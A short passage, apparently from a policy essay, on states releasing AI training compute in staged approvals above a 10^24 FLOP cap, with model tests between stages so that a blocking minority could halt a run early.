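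States could also release the permitted computation in stages. The German developer might train up to the cap of 10^24 FLOP and then need approval for each further 5 × 10^23, based on tests of the model so far. If tests after the second of these stages produced alarming results, the run would stop at 2 × 10^24 instead of 3 × 10^24. The developer would still have a model trained with twice the normal limit, and the tests might miss an ability that appeared only after later adjustment. But a minority able to block the next stage could act before training finished, which none of the annual or six-year renewals would allow.
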